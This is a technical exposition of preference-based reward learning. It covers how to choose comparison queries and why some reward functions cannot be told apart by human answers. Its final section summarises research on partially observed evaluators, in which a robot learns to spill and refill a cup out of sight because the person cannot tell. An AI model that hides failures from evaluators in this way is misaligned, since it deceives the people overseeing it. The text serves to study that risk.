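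A shop could show such a set as a recommendation, in which case its value is the expected reward of the option the person picks. It could also show the set as a question and recommend whatever looks best after the answer. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that when the person makes no mistakes and the machine looks only one question ahead, the best recommendation set of size $k$ is also the best query of size $k$, so there is no trade-off between the two uses.

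The proof improves any set $S$ by replacing each option with what the machine would recommend if the person picked that option. This gives a new set $T(S)$. If the machine uses $S$ as a question, it then gives the person the member of $T(S)$ that corresponds to their answer. A person who could choose freely from $T(S)$ would do at least as well, so recommending $T(S)$ is worth at least as much as using $S$ as a question. Using a set as a question is also worth at least as much as recommending it, because the machine can give the person whatever they pick. No query can therefore be worth more than the best recommendation set, because applying $T$ to the query would produce a recommendation set worth at least as much.

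In the cat home, the best pair is the near route and the wide route. A person who makes no mistakes would get 10 or 8 from it, depending on what they want, for an average of 9. As a question, the pair is worth 9 − 8 = 1, which equals the value of perfect information. With a 10% error rate, the pair is worth 8.5 both as a recommendation and as a basis for the robot's choice, so its value as a question is the 0.5 found above.

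*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) extends the result to people who make mistakes. The result still holds with a fixed error rate if sets may have fewer than $k$ options, and it holds approximately under the Bradley–Terry formula. With two options, a person loses at most $0.279/\beta$ on average by picking the wrong one. This maximum occurs when the better option leads by $1.279/\beta$ and the person errs 22% of the time. The best recommendation pair for an error-free person therefore falls short of the best query by at most $0.279/\beta$.

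They also show that a machine gains nothing by asking an error-free person about options it could not provide, such as a video of a room without a cat when the robot works near one. But the result assumes that the machine may ask about any option it can provide, and the cup robot's query set does not include the two routes past the cat.

The shortcut saves a lot of time. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports a test with 506 options. Finding the best query directly took two weeks, and finding the best recommendation set exactly took two days. A greedy search, which adds one option at a time, took 0.93 seconds, and applying $T$ repeatedly until the set stopped changing took 0.05 seconds.

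That last method can get stuck. If the cup robot started from a pair of videos without a cat, the wide route would be its best choice after either answer, so $T$ would return the wide route alone, and applying $T$ again would change nothing. Viappiani and Boutilier therefore tried several ways to pick the starting set. In their simulations with 187 rental apartments and error-free users, greedy search needed roughly 10 to 15 two-way questions to find the user's best apartment. With noisier users and a set of 506 houses, it got stuck at a second-best house in a few runs.

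### Maximum regret

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, observe that quite different weights can make a robot behave the same way. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths fell into a few clusters, because many sets of weights led to nearly the same path.

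Their method compares pairs of hypotheses, each of which has a best path. For each pair, it computes the regret, which is how much the person would lose if the robot followed one hypothesis's best path and the other hypothesis were true. It adds the regrets in both directions, multiplies the sum by the probabilities of the two hypotheses, and shows the person the pair of paths with the highest score. Wilde and colleagues express regret as a ratio of costs. If we use differences in reward instead, the near and wide routes in the cat home score $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot (2 + 8) = 2.5$. In a home without a cat, B and C have the same best path, so they score 0.

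Wilde and colleagues compared this regret rule with the information gain method of Bıyık and colleagues on three simulated tasks, with ten questions per run. On a driving task with four features, information gain produced more accurate weights, but the final paths were about equally good. On a version with more features, the regret rule found a path within a few per cent of optimal in three quarters of the runs by the eighth question. With information gain, the median path was still about 5% worse than optimal after ten. In the third task, a mobile robot crossed a site with 18 areas that the user might want it to use or avoid. The regret rule found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions, while paths chosen with information gain were still about 15% worse than optimal on average after eight.

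The regret rule's questions were also easier to answer. On the first driving task, simulated users answered correctly with probability 0.94 under the regret rule and 0.84 under information gain. This is likely because two paths with high regret differ a lot in what the person cares about.

The rule can be slow to compute because it needs the best path for every hypothesis it considers. It also ignores what the machine would do after the answer. In the cat home, the score would be 2.5 whether the person is right 90% or 75% of the time, although the answer is worth 0.5 in the first case and nothing in the second.

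### Asking about the difference between two plans

Maximum regret can only compare whole paths that are optimal under some hypothesis. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) allows any kind of question, including requests to rate a single object.

In their example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it does not know. It can take only four steps, and two plans might be best. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear. One plan also collects the apple and the other the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward function would ask the person to rate all four foods. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

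The method draws several reward functions from the current beliefs and finds a good policy for each. A policy is a rule for what the robot does in each situation. The method then selects the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, and chooses the question with the largest information gain about that difference. Lindner and colleagues considered choosing questions to identify the best policy instead. They rejected this because it would require a probability for every possible policy, and because it does not matter which policy is best when the leading ones are almost equally good.

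The advantage was largest in two simulated tasks where a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a target. After 20 questions, a swimming robot trained with this method fell short of the best achievable reward by 2.4, compared with 13.3 for information gain about the whole reward function and 11.8 for random questions. For a four-legged robot, the shortfalls were 2.2, 17.2 and 15. Information gain did no better than random questions in either task, probably because it used questions on parts of the corridor that no good policy depended on. On the driving task, information gain did nearly as well as the new method.

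With neural networks and 1,400 comparisons per run, the new method learned faster on average across a set of standard movement tasks, but did worse than random questions on a few. It also took about 80 hours on a graphics processor instead of 20, because it has to keep training the candidate policies. Lindner and colleagues recommend it where answers cost more than computing time.

### Predicting the answers that matter

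The methods so far need to know which actions the machine can take. A machine may know less than that and still have a good idea of the situations it will meet. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, represent such situations by a distribution over target questions $Q_*$, and score a candidate question by how much its answer $y$ would tell the machine about the answer $y_*$ to a target:

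$$\mathrm{EPIG}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{Q_*}\bigl[\, I(y; y_* \mid Q, Q_*) \,\bigr]$$

This is called the expected predictive information gain. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to David MacKay, who proposed it in 1992 under another name. *When, Where, How* (2026) points out that the score for a single target is zero exactly when no possible answer would change the machine's prediction for that target.

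Bickford Smith and colleagues give an extreme example of how far the two kinds of information gain can diverge. A machine is learning a curve but needs to know it only between 0 and 1. The curve's height at one point reveals a lot about nearby points and almost nothing about distant ones. The machine takes noisy measurements at the points $M, 2M, \dots, M^2$, where $M$ is a large number. Each measurement provides about half a bit of information about the curve, since the points are too far apart for that information to overlap much. As $M$ grows, the total information about the curve grows without limit, while the information about the stretch between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero.

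Something similar happens in practice when a machine chooses from a large, messy collection of examples. A bigger collection contains more obscure examples, and ordinary information gain tends to favour them. In an experiment by Bickford Smith and colleagues, predictions got worse as the collection grew.

The target need not be a question the machine can ask. The cup robot could take "near or wide, with a cat in the room?" as its target and look for available questions that help predict its answer. Every video without a cat would score 0. If the robot could ask whether it may pass near the cat, that question would score 0.32 bits when both answers are 90% accurate. This is less than the 0.531 bits the question provides about B and C, because the answer to the target is also noisy.

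*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the World Values Survey, in which respondents in the United States and Britain each answered about 130 questions on topics such as religion, politics and trust. The program picks the question that would best predict a person's other answers, updates its picture of the person, and stops when the best remaining question scores far below the first one. With 6% of the questionnaire, it achieved 94% of the improvement in prediction that came from using every answer, while standard adaptive testing achieved at most 42%. The program read recorded answers instead of interviewing people, so the test doesn't show how they would have responded to a shorter, reordered survey.

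Predicting answers is still a different goal from making a good decision. An answer about the cat that is right 75% of the time improves the robot's predictions but doesn't change its route. The score also depends on which targets are chosen.

### Learning the reward only as far as it matters

Evan Ellis and colleagues, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer define what counts as knowing the reward function well enough. The designer supplies an alignment function $f(h, h')$, which scores how similar two reward functions are in the respects that matter. The function might compare how the two rank a list of trajectories, or which answers they predict to a set of questions.

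Ideally, the machine would ask the questions after which its beliefs match the person's true reward function best. It cannot compute that match, because it doesn't know the true reward function. Ellis and colleagues therefore let a second hypothesis, drawn from the same beliefs, stand in for the truth. The machine looks for the question after which two hypotheses drawn at random would be most alike:

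$$\sum_y P(y \mid Q)\;\mathbb{E}_{h,\,h' \sim P(\cdot \mid y, Q)}\bigl[f(h,h')\bigr]$$

In this form, the machine would have to draw new samples for every possible answer to every candidate question. Bayes' rule avoids this. The new probability of $h$ is the old one times $P(y \mid h, Q)/P(y \mid Q)$, and the same goes for $h'$. The product of the two has $P(y \mid Q)^2$ in the denominator, and one of these factors cancels against the $P(y \mid Q)$ in front:

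$$\sum_y \frac{\mathbb{E}_{h,\,h' \sim P(\cdot)}\bigl[P(y \mid h, Q)\,P(y \mid h', Q)\,f(h,h')\bigr]}{P(y \mid Q)}$$

Now all the samples come from the current beliefs, and the machine can use the same ones for every candidate question.

Information gain is a special case. If $f$ is the logarithm of the probability that $h$ will have after the answer, the average of $f$ is the negative of the remaining entropy, so maximising it is the same as maximising information gain. This $f$ isn't really a measure of likeness, because it ignores $h'$ and changes with every answer. Ellis and colleagues admit that this stretches the notation slightly.

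### When further questions stop helping

In the cup example, let $f$ be 0 if two hypotheses recommend the same route and −1 if they do not. In the cat home, two hypotheses drawn at random recommend different routes half the time, so the average of $f$ is −0.5. After a 90% accurate answer about the cat, the hypotheses have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the average rises to $-2 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.1 = -0.18$. An answer about a video without a cat leaves the average at −0.5. In a home without a cat, B and C recommend the same route, so the average is already 0 and no question can raise it.

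In the last of these cases, described by Ellis and colleagues, all the remaining hypotheses are equivalent according to $f$, so further queries don't help even if the machine is still uncertain which hypothesis is true. This is a good reason to stop, because the machine has learned everything the designer asked for.

The cup robot in the home with a cat, whose videos show no cats, is in a worse position. No available query can raise its average of $f$ either, but that average remains at −0.5. Both robots have one bit of uncertainty and an information gain of zero for every query, so information gain doesn't distinguish the two situations. The average of $f$ differs between them, and so does the value of perfect information, which is 0 in the home without a cat and 1 in the home with one.

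Choosing questions greedily comes with a guarantee only if returns diminish after every possible answer. Ellis and colleagues concede that the commonly used criteria do not meet this condition. The cat question does not meet it either, because two opposite answers cancel out, as they do for information gain.

### Three tests of the alignment method

Ellis and colleagues tested three alignment functions, each of which compares two reward functions. The first checks whether each reward function gives a high probability to the answers that fit the other. The second turns each reward function into probabilities of choosing among a list of trajectories, and measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities. The third is minus the EPIC distance, an existing measure that ignores certain differences that don't affect the best behaviour. In every experiment, the machine asked its questions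 in one setting, the source, and had to use the reward function in another, the target. The simulated users gave the answer that fitted their reward function about 95% of the time.

The first experiment used artificial trajectories described by 15 numbers. Ten of these numbers were always close to 1 or −1 in the target setting but varied freely in the source. Over 50 random reward functions, both alignment functions tested beat information gain, and each did best on its own measure.

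The second experiment simulated a robot arm that feeds a patient and has to learn where to hold the spoon. The questions showed one make of arm, but the learned reward was for another. All three alignment functions beat information gain on all three measures.

For the third, the researchers took comments from two Reddit forums, one where people ask vets for advice and one about philosophy. The machine had to learn a simulated user's idea of good writing from comments on the first forum and apply it to the second. It described each comment by its emotional tone, its readability and its relevance to the original post. Information gain again did worse than the two alignment functions tested. The function based on predicted answers scored higher than the other even on the other's own measure, which Ellis and colleagues think may be because questions were chosen one at a time.

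These experiments show that it helps to give the machine information about where it will use what it learns, but they don't show that this method is the best way to do so. Information gain did not use the target setting. The experiments did not include random questions or expected predictive information gain, the obvious competitor that does use the target setting. All the answers came from simulated users whose reward functions had the form that the machine assumed.

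### Decisions that come later

A machine that asks only what its current decision requires may be unprepared for later ones. A robot in a home without a cat has no reason to ask about cats. If the family then gets one, the robot will not have learned which route to take. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that because their method is designed for a single environment, it might not be the best choice for learning a reward function that carries over to others.

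Wilde and colleagues provide some evidence on how serious this objection is. They generated 40 random users for the driving task and 200 imperfect estimates of each user's weights. They then tested whether the error in the weights or the error in the robot's path better predicted the path error in new scenarios, where the other car started from a different position. The correlation was 0.92 for the path error and only 0.28 for the weight error. With more features, the figures were 0.80 and 0.27. For the mobile robot, neither error predicted the path error in new scenarios. The features of the driving task, such as speed and distance to the other car, matter in every scenario. The mobile robot's features describe particular areas of the site, so a route through one area gives no information about what the user wants in another. The objection is therefore serious when later decisions depend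 on features that don't affect the current one.

Information gain would not necessarily prepare the machine better. On the mobile robot task, the machine learned the weights just as poorly with information gain as with the regret rule, because ten questions are far too few to settle 19 weights. Trying to learn everything is reasonable only if the machine can ask enough questions. Information gain also depends on how finely the designer divides the hypotheses. If the designer split C into a hundred versions that differ only in the exact distance to keep from the cat, the machine would have several more bits to learn, and it might use its questions to determine that distance to the centimetre.

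A better remedy is to include the later decisions in the calculation. If the machine may face several decisions $d$, each with probability $P(d)$, the value of a question is the weighted sum

$$\sum_d P(d)\,\mathrm{VOI}_d(Q)$$

If there is a 20% chance that the family will get a cat, a 90% accurate answer about cats is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for one cup. If the robot would then carry a thousand cups past the cat, the answer is worth 100. The target distribution of Bickford Smith and colleagues and the alignment function of Ellis and colleagues can account for later situations in the same way. Lindner and colleagues suggest extending their method to a distribution of environments.

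A designer has to guess these probabilities, and will sometimes leave out a situation that later occurs. The loss from such an omission depends on whether the robot can still ask. If the robot notices the cat and the person is at home, it can ask then, and families who never get a cat never have to answer the question. If nobody is home, it has to take the wide route and loses 1 on average compared with knowing the truth.

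A question with zero information gain has zero value for every decision, so the weighted sum stays zero when later decisions are included, however likely they are. Even if the family were certain to get a cat, the robot would learn nothing useful from another video of an empty room.

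## Hypotheses that predict the same answer to every question

Two hypotheses are indistinguishable if they give every answer to every query in the query set the same probability:

$$P(y \mid h, Q) = P(y \mid h', Q) \quad \text{for every query } Q \text{ and every answer } y$$

The cup robot's videos show no cats, so hypotheses B and C predict the same answer to every question it can ask. Its hypotheses therefore fall into two classes, {A} and {B, C}.

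### Frozen odds

No question from the query set can change the relative odds of two indistinguishable hypotheses. After $n$ answers, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(h \mid y_1,\dots,y_n)}{P(h' \mid y_1,\dots,y_n)} = \frac{P(h)}{P(h')} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i \mid h, Q_i)}{P(y_i \mid h', Q_i)}$$

Every factor in the product is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Adaptive questioning doesn't change this, because the choice of each query depends only on the answers the machine has already received, so its probability is the same under both hypotheses and cancels out. The result therefore holds whether the machine chooses queries by information gain, by regret or at random.

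Conversely, if two hypotheses make different predictions about even one query, the machine can keep repeating that query. As long as the answers are independent and one of the two hypotheses is true, the odds in favour of the true one will eventually exceed any chosen threshold.

Answers never change the odds between hypotheses in the same class, so they cannot correct a rough prior there as they often do elsewhere. Suppose the designer had given B a probability of 0.45 and C 0.05, instead of 0.25 each. The odds would stay at 9 to 1 however many videos the person watched. Once the answers had nearly ruled out A, the robot would be about 90% sure that it may pass near the cat, and it would take the near route in the home with a cat. That belief would come entirely from the designer's guess. The problem is worse for a program that keeps only one best-fitting reward function, because it settles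 on B or C by accident and keeps no record of the other.

### Two parts of the uncertainty

Let $c$ stand for the class that contains the true hypothesis. The entropy of the hypotheses then splits into a part between classes and a part within them:

$$H(h) = H(c) + \sum_c P(c)\,H(h \mid c)$$

The entropy inside each class, $H(h \mid c)$, never changes, because the odds inside the class are fixed. Only the class probabilities $P(c)$ change. In the cup example, {A} has one member and an entropy of 0, while {B, C} has two equally likely members and an entropy of 1 bit. The within-class part, in bits, therefore equals the probability of {B, C}.

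| Answers so far | Between classes | Within classes | Total entropy | Gain of the next query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.500 | 0.531 |
| One "fast" | 0.469 | 0.100 | 0.569 | 0.211 |
| One "slow" | 0.469 | 0.900 | 1.369 | 0.211 |
| Two "slow" | 0.095 | 0.988 | 1.083 | 0.030 |
| Three "slow" | 0.015 | 0.999 | 1.014 | 0.003 |

After one "slow", the within-class part rises from 0.5 to 0.9 bits, because the person is now more likely to be someone whose wishes about the cat the robot does not know. After one "fast", it falls to 0.1 bits. The two answers are equally likely at the start, so the expected value stays at 0.5 bits. No query in the set changes this expected value, because the expected probability of each class after an answer equals its probability before. The information gain therefore comes entirely from the between-class part, which falls from 1 bit to 0.469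 bits after either answer.

If the person keeps answering "slow", the total entropy approaches 1 bit and the gain of every available query approaches zero. If the person keeps answering "fast", the total entropy approaches zero. Averaged over the prior, unlimited questioning would leave 0.5 bits. This uncertainty is irreducible only for the current query set, since adding a single video with a cat in it could reduce it.

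A designer can't determine from total entropy how much of the uncertainty the questions can remove. If A and B were the only hypotheses and equally likely, the robot would also have 1 bit of uncertainty, and further questions could remove all of it.

### Nearly indistinguishable hypotheses

Suppose the robot finds a pair of videos in which a cat sleeps in the far corner of the room. Under B, the person has a 50% chance of picking the video in which the robot stays further from the corner, and under C the chance is 55%. The person's answers can now distinguish the two hypotheses, but only weakly.

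The number of answers needed is easiest to calculate from the logarithm of the odds, because each type of answer changes it by a fixed amount. If C is true, 55% of the answers raise the log odds of C by $\ln(0.55/0.50) = 0.095$ and the other 45% lower them by $\ln(0.50/0.45) = 0.105$, so the average rise is 0.005 per answer. Getting from even odds to 19 to 1 requires a rise of $\ln 19 = 2.94$, which takes about 590 answers on average. If the hypotheses gave the answer probabilities of 10% and 90%, the average rise would be 1.76 and the same calculation would give about two answers.

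The number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of the difference in probability. If the hypotheses predicted 50% and 52.5%, the robot would need about 2,350 answers. Participants in Bıyık and colleagues' human studies answered 30 questions per task, so for most practical purposes a difference of five percentage points is as bad as no difference.

### What comparisons can determine

With three hypotheses, a designer can find the classes by inspection. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked them out for the set of all possible reward functions. They describe a source of data as a function $f$ that takes the true reward function and returns everything a machine could learn from that source with unlimited data. For comparison queries, $f(R)$ is the complete list of answer probabilities.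 Grouping together reward functions with $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$ gives the invariance partition of $f$, whose groups are the classes of indistinguishable hypotheses.

In this setting, each step from state $s$ through action $a$ to the next state $s'$ has a reward $R(s,a,s')$. The return of a trajectory is the sum of these rewards, each multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is how many steps ahead the reward is. The discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so later rewards count for less.

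Suppose the person compares complete trajectories and answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula with a known $\beta$. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited answers then determine the reward function except for two kinds of change. One is any change to the reward of steps that cannot occur in a trajectory from a starting state. The cup robot has this problem because B and C differ only in the reward for passing near a cat, and no video contains such a step.

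The other is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of every step. The added terms cancel along a trajectory, except for $-\Phi(s_0)$ at the starting state $s_0$. If $\Phi$ is the same for all starting states, every return shifts by the same amount and no comparison changes. For example, a reward function could give the robot 5 points for lifting the cup and take away 5 for putting it down. Every complete carry includes both, so (ignoring discounting) comparing complete carries cannot reveal whether the person's reward function does this.

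Comparing fragments of trajectories would reveal it. The person could compare a single step with an empty fragment, which has a return of 0. If they prefer the step with probability $P$, the formula gives its reward directly:

$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

With fragments, only the rewards of impossible steps remain unknown.

If a person never makes mistakes, their answers show which trajectory is better but not by how much. Suppose one hypothesis assigns 10 to a fast carry, 8 to a slow carry and 0 to a spill, while another assigns them 10, 2 and 0. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, so an error-free person would answer every comparison of two outcomes identically under either hypothesis. A person who follows the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta = 1$ would choose the fast carry over the slow one 88% of the time under the first hypothesis and 99.97% of the time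 under the second, so the frequency of their mistakes indicates the size of the difference.

The size matters when outcomes are uncertain. If carrying the cup fast spills it half the time, a fast carry is worth 5 under both hypotheses. That is worse than a slow carry under the first hypothesis and better under the second.

Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage of noisy answers depends on the exact form of the noise. With the fixed 10% error rate of the cup example, the person picks the better option 90% of the time however much better it is, so the machine could learn only the order of the options, even from unlimited answers. The machine also has to see the same comparison many times to estimate a frequency. With ten or thirty answers in all, it can hardly tell 88% from 99.97% for any one pair.

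### Harmless and consequential ambiguity

A machine rarely needs to know the reward function exactly. Skalse and colleagues describe the use of a reward function as another function, $g$, which might return the best policy in a given environment. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data source if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$. In other words, whenever the answers cannot separate two reward functions, the two must lead to the same result.

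Ambiguity within a class is harmless if all the hypotheses in the class recommend the same action in the situations where the machine will act. Otherwise it is consequential. The cup robot's uncertainty about B and C is therefore consequential only in a home with a cat. Because this test does not depend on the answers, a designer can list the classes a query set will leave and check the actions their members recommend before asking any questions.

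Skalse and colleagues find that Bradley–Terry comparisons of trajectories determine the best policy if the machine acts in the environment where it learned. Demonstrations do too, under the usual models of how people act. Potential shaping doesn't change the best policy there because it shifts all returns from the same starting state equally. However, error-free comparisons can fail to determine the best policy when outcomes are uncertain, as the spill example shows. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) applies the same approach to comparisons with four possible answers. It first characterises the reward functions that produce the same answer probabilities, then studies which guarantees still hold.

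Ambiguity that is harmless for one use can matter for another, even within a single environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a machine that watches someone who always acts optimally. The machine can learn which policies are best, but in all except the very simplest environments, some pairs of reward functions have the same best policies and rank the others differently. A robot that had learned only the best route might have no basis for choosing an alternative when that route was blocked.

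Processing the answers further can't resolve consequential ambiguity. Anything a program computes from a data source is at least as ambiguous as the source, so training a larger reward model on the same videos would give no more information about the cat.

### Moving to a new environment

The test gives much worse results when a machine learns in one environment and acts in another. In the cup example, the obvious cause is that the new home has a cat, which never appeared in the videos. Skalse and colleagues prove that serious problems can arise even when the environment contains nothing new and only the probabilities change.

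Their theorem concerns data that reveal only the average reward of an action. Let $\tau_1(s,a)$ be the distribution over next states in the training environment and $\tau_2(s,a)$ the distribution in the new one. A machine with such data cannot distinguish the true reward function $R_1$ from any $R_2$ that has the same average reward under $\tau_1$ for every state and action. The theorem states that for any target $L(s,a)$ whatsoever, there is such an $R_2$ with

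$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau_2(s,a)}\bigl[R_2(s,a,s')\bigr] = L(s,a)$$

wherever $\tau_1(s,a)$ and $\tau_2(s,a)$ differ. The proof is short. For each state and action, the rewards $R_2(s,a,s')$ have to satisfy two linear equations, one fixing the average under $\tau_1$ and the other fixing the average under $\tau_2$. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution.

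Suppose a fast carry spills the cup 10% of the time in the training home and 20% of the time in a new home with a slippery floor. The person's true reward is 10 without a spill and 0 with one, so a fast carry earns an average of 9 in the training home and 8 in the new one.

| Reward without a spill | Reward with a spill | Average in the training home | Average in the new home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
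| 118 | −972 | 9 | −100 |
| −82 | 828 | 9 | 100 |

A machine given only the average of 9 could not rule out any of these rows. In the new home, it might never carry the cup fast, or it might carry it fast and treat a spill as the better outcome.

The theorem has three conditions. The first is that the reward may depend on the next state $s'$, in this example on whether the cup spilled. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, it cannot be redistributed between outcomes.

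The second condition is that the data cannot separate reward functions with the same averages. This holds for any data a program can compute from the expected returns of actions, including demonstrations under the usual models. It does not hold for Bradley–Terry comparisons of trajectories. The person sees whether the cup spilled in each video, so their answers determine the reward of each outcome separately. But if the robot asked in words whether to carry the cup fast or slowly, a person who judged by the average result would reveal only the average, and the theorem would apply.

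The third condition is that the theorem covers only states and actions whose outcome probabilities differ between the two environments. The averages stay correct for all other states and actions.

The result also describes the worst case, and the false reward functions in the table are extreme. If the designer knew that all rewards lie between −20 and 20, an average of 9 in the training home would restrict the average in the new home to between 5.8 and 10.2. But Skalse and Abate prove that without such restrictions, if the outcome probabilities differ at all, however slightly, data of this kind can't rule out reward functions that are as far from the truth in the new environment as their distance measure allows. They add that a learner that prefers simple reward functions may still do well if the true one is simple.

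A change in the discount factor can make harmless ambiguity consequential, even when the queries compare complete trajectories. For example, potential shaping with $\gamma = 0.9$ might use a $\Phi$ that is 100 while the cup stands on the kitchen table and 0 otherwise. Putting the cup there then adds 90 to the reward, and every later step with the cup on the table subtracts 10. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later penalties add up to 90, so shaping makes no difference. With the same reward function and a discount factor of 0.99, they would add up to 990, and a machine would avoid putting the cup on the table even though the person has nothing against it.

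For a machine that learns by watching people act, limiting the reward to states and actions does not make transfer safe. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found every reward function that fits a given policy $\pi$, assuming that the person trades off reward against randomness in their actions:

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

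Here $\lambda$ measures the randomness, and $v$ can be any function of the state. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find, but the policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, so one number per state remains free. The formula depends on $\tau$, the outcome probabilities in the environment where the person acted, so two reward functions that fit equally well there can lead to different behaviour in another environment.

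*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the simplest example, in which the reward is the logarithm of how often the person chooses each action ($v = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$). This reward fits the observed behaviour perfectly by treating every habit as a preference, but its predictions for a new environment may be wrong. Observing the same person in a second, sufficiently different environment can remove this kind of ambiguity.

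### Wishes and biases that produce the same behaviour

So far the machine has been given a model of how wishes turn into behaviour. If it has to learn that model too, the ambiguity is much harder to remove. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The planner $p$ contains all the person's skills and biases, and turns the reward function $R$ into a policy $p(R)$. The machine observes the policy and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it.

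Any reward function fits any policy, because some planner will produce that policy from that reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann give three extreme explanations of a person's behavior. The person may want nothing and act as they do regardless. They may be perfectly rational and want what they do, with a reward of 1 for each action they take and 0 for every other action. Or they may be perfectly irrational, want the opposite of everything they do, and always choose the worst action available.

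A preference for simple explanations does not exclude such pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A short program can construct each of the three extreme pairs from the policy. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so none can be much simpler than these three. If a sensible pair $(p, R)$ fits, so does $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function and then does what $p$ does. The second pair fits because the two minus signs cancel, and it is almost exactly as simple as the first.

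Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is probably more complicated than the extreme ones, since it must describe human biases in detail. In a well-known experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A correct planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine. They prove the rest of their argument, but the proof depends on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. They therefore limit their result to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems a fair restriction.

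The same problem affects comparison queries. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the difference in reward, so reversing both signs leaves the predicted answers unchanged. Suppose the cup robot had another hypothesis, D, that the person wants speed but picks the video they like less 90% of the time. D would predict the same answers as B and C. In a home without a cat, the uncertainty about B and C was harmless, but adding D would make the uncertainty matter, because under D the robot should carry the cup quickly.

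Showing the person more environments solved the problem with the cat, but it need not help here. If the person answers contrarily everywhere, D fits their answers everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs normative assumptions, which concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A prior that gives D one thousandth of the probability of B is such an assumption, and D will stay unlikely because no answer changes these odds. Designers can still try to learn what people want, but they have to supply some assumptions about human rationality, because no observations can replace them.

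Contrary people are rare, but distracted ones are not. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses a response model in which the log odds of choosing option $i$ over option $j$ are

$$\ln\frac{q_{ij}}{1 - q_{ij}} = \beta_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j) + \eta_{ij}$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the probability of choosing $i$, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the rewards, $\beta_{ij}$ is the attention the person pays to the difference, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default tendency to pick $i$ whatever its reward. If someone picks the slow video 90% of the time, the log odds are 2.2. They may pay full attention ($\beta_{ij} = 1$) and value the slow carry 2.2 more than the fast one. They may equally well value it 1 less, with a default tendency of 3.2 towards whichever video appears on the left, if the slow one always does.

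For any choice of rewards and attention, some set of default tendencies fits the data exactly, so neither a larger model nor more answers of the same kind can determine which rewards are correct. If the designer can rule out default tendencies, the option the person picks more often must have the higher reward. How much higher remains unknown, because low attention to a large difference in reward produces the same answers as high attention to a small one.

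### People who see only part of what happened

Ambiguity can also remain when the person is sensible and the machine has a perfect model of how they answer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people who judge a machine's behaviour without seeing all of it. They form a belief about what happened from what they observe, and compare options by their expected return under that belief.

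The paper's smallest example has three actions, two of which look the same to the person. Suppose the cup robot works out of sight, so the person sees only the cup that arrives. The robot can carry a full cup carefully (true reward 10), bring a half-full cup (6), or spill everything on the way and refill the cup at the end (0). When a full cup arrives, the person assigns probability 0.9 to a careful carry and 0.1 to a spill, so they value it at 9.

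| Action | What the person sees | True reward | Another reward that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful carry | Full cup | 10 | 8 |
| Half-full cup | Half-full cup | 6 | 6 |
| Spill and refill | Full cup | 0 | 18 |

The reward function in the last column also makes the full cup worth 9, since 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 18 = 9. The person would therefore give the same answers with the same probabilities under both reward functions. A machine that learned the wrong one would spill the cup every time, even though that is the worst action. Lang and colleagues prove that this can happen whatever the true rewards of the three actions are, as long as the person considers both hidden actions possible.

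They also describe the ambiguity in general. Let $G$ be the true return of each sequence of states. Another return function $\tilde{G}$ fits all the answers exactly when

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ satisfies two conditions. For every observation, the average of $G'$ under the person's belief must be zero, so that the person's valuation stays the same. $G'$ must also be a possible return function, meaning a discounted sum of rewards for individual states. The constant $c$ is as harmless as potential shaping, but $G'$ can change which policy is best.

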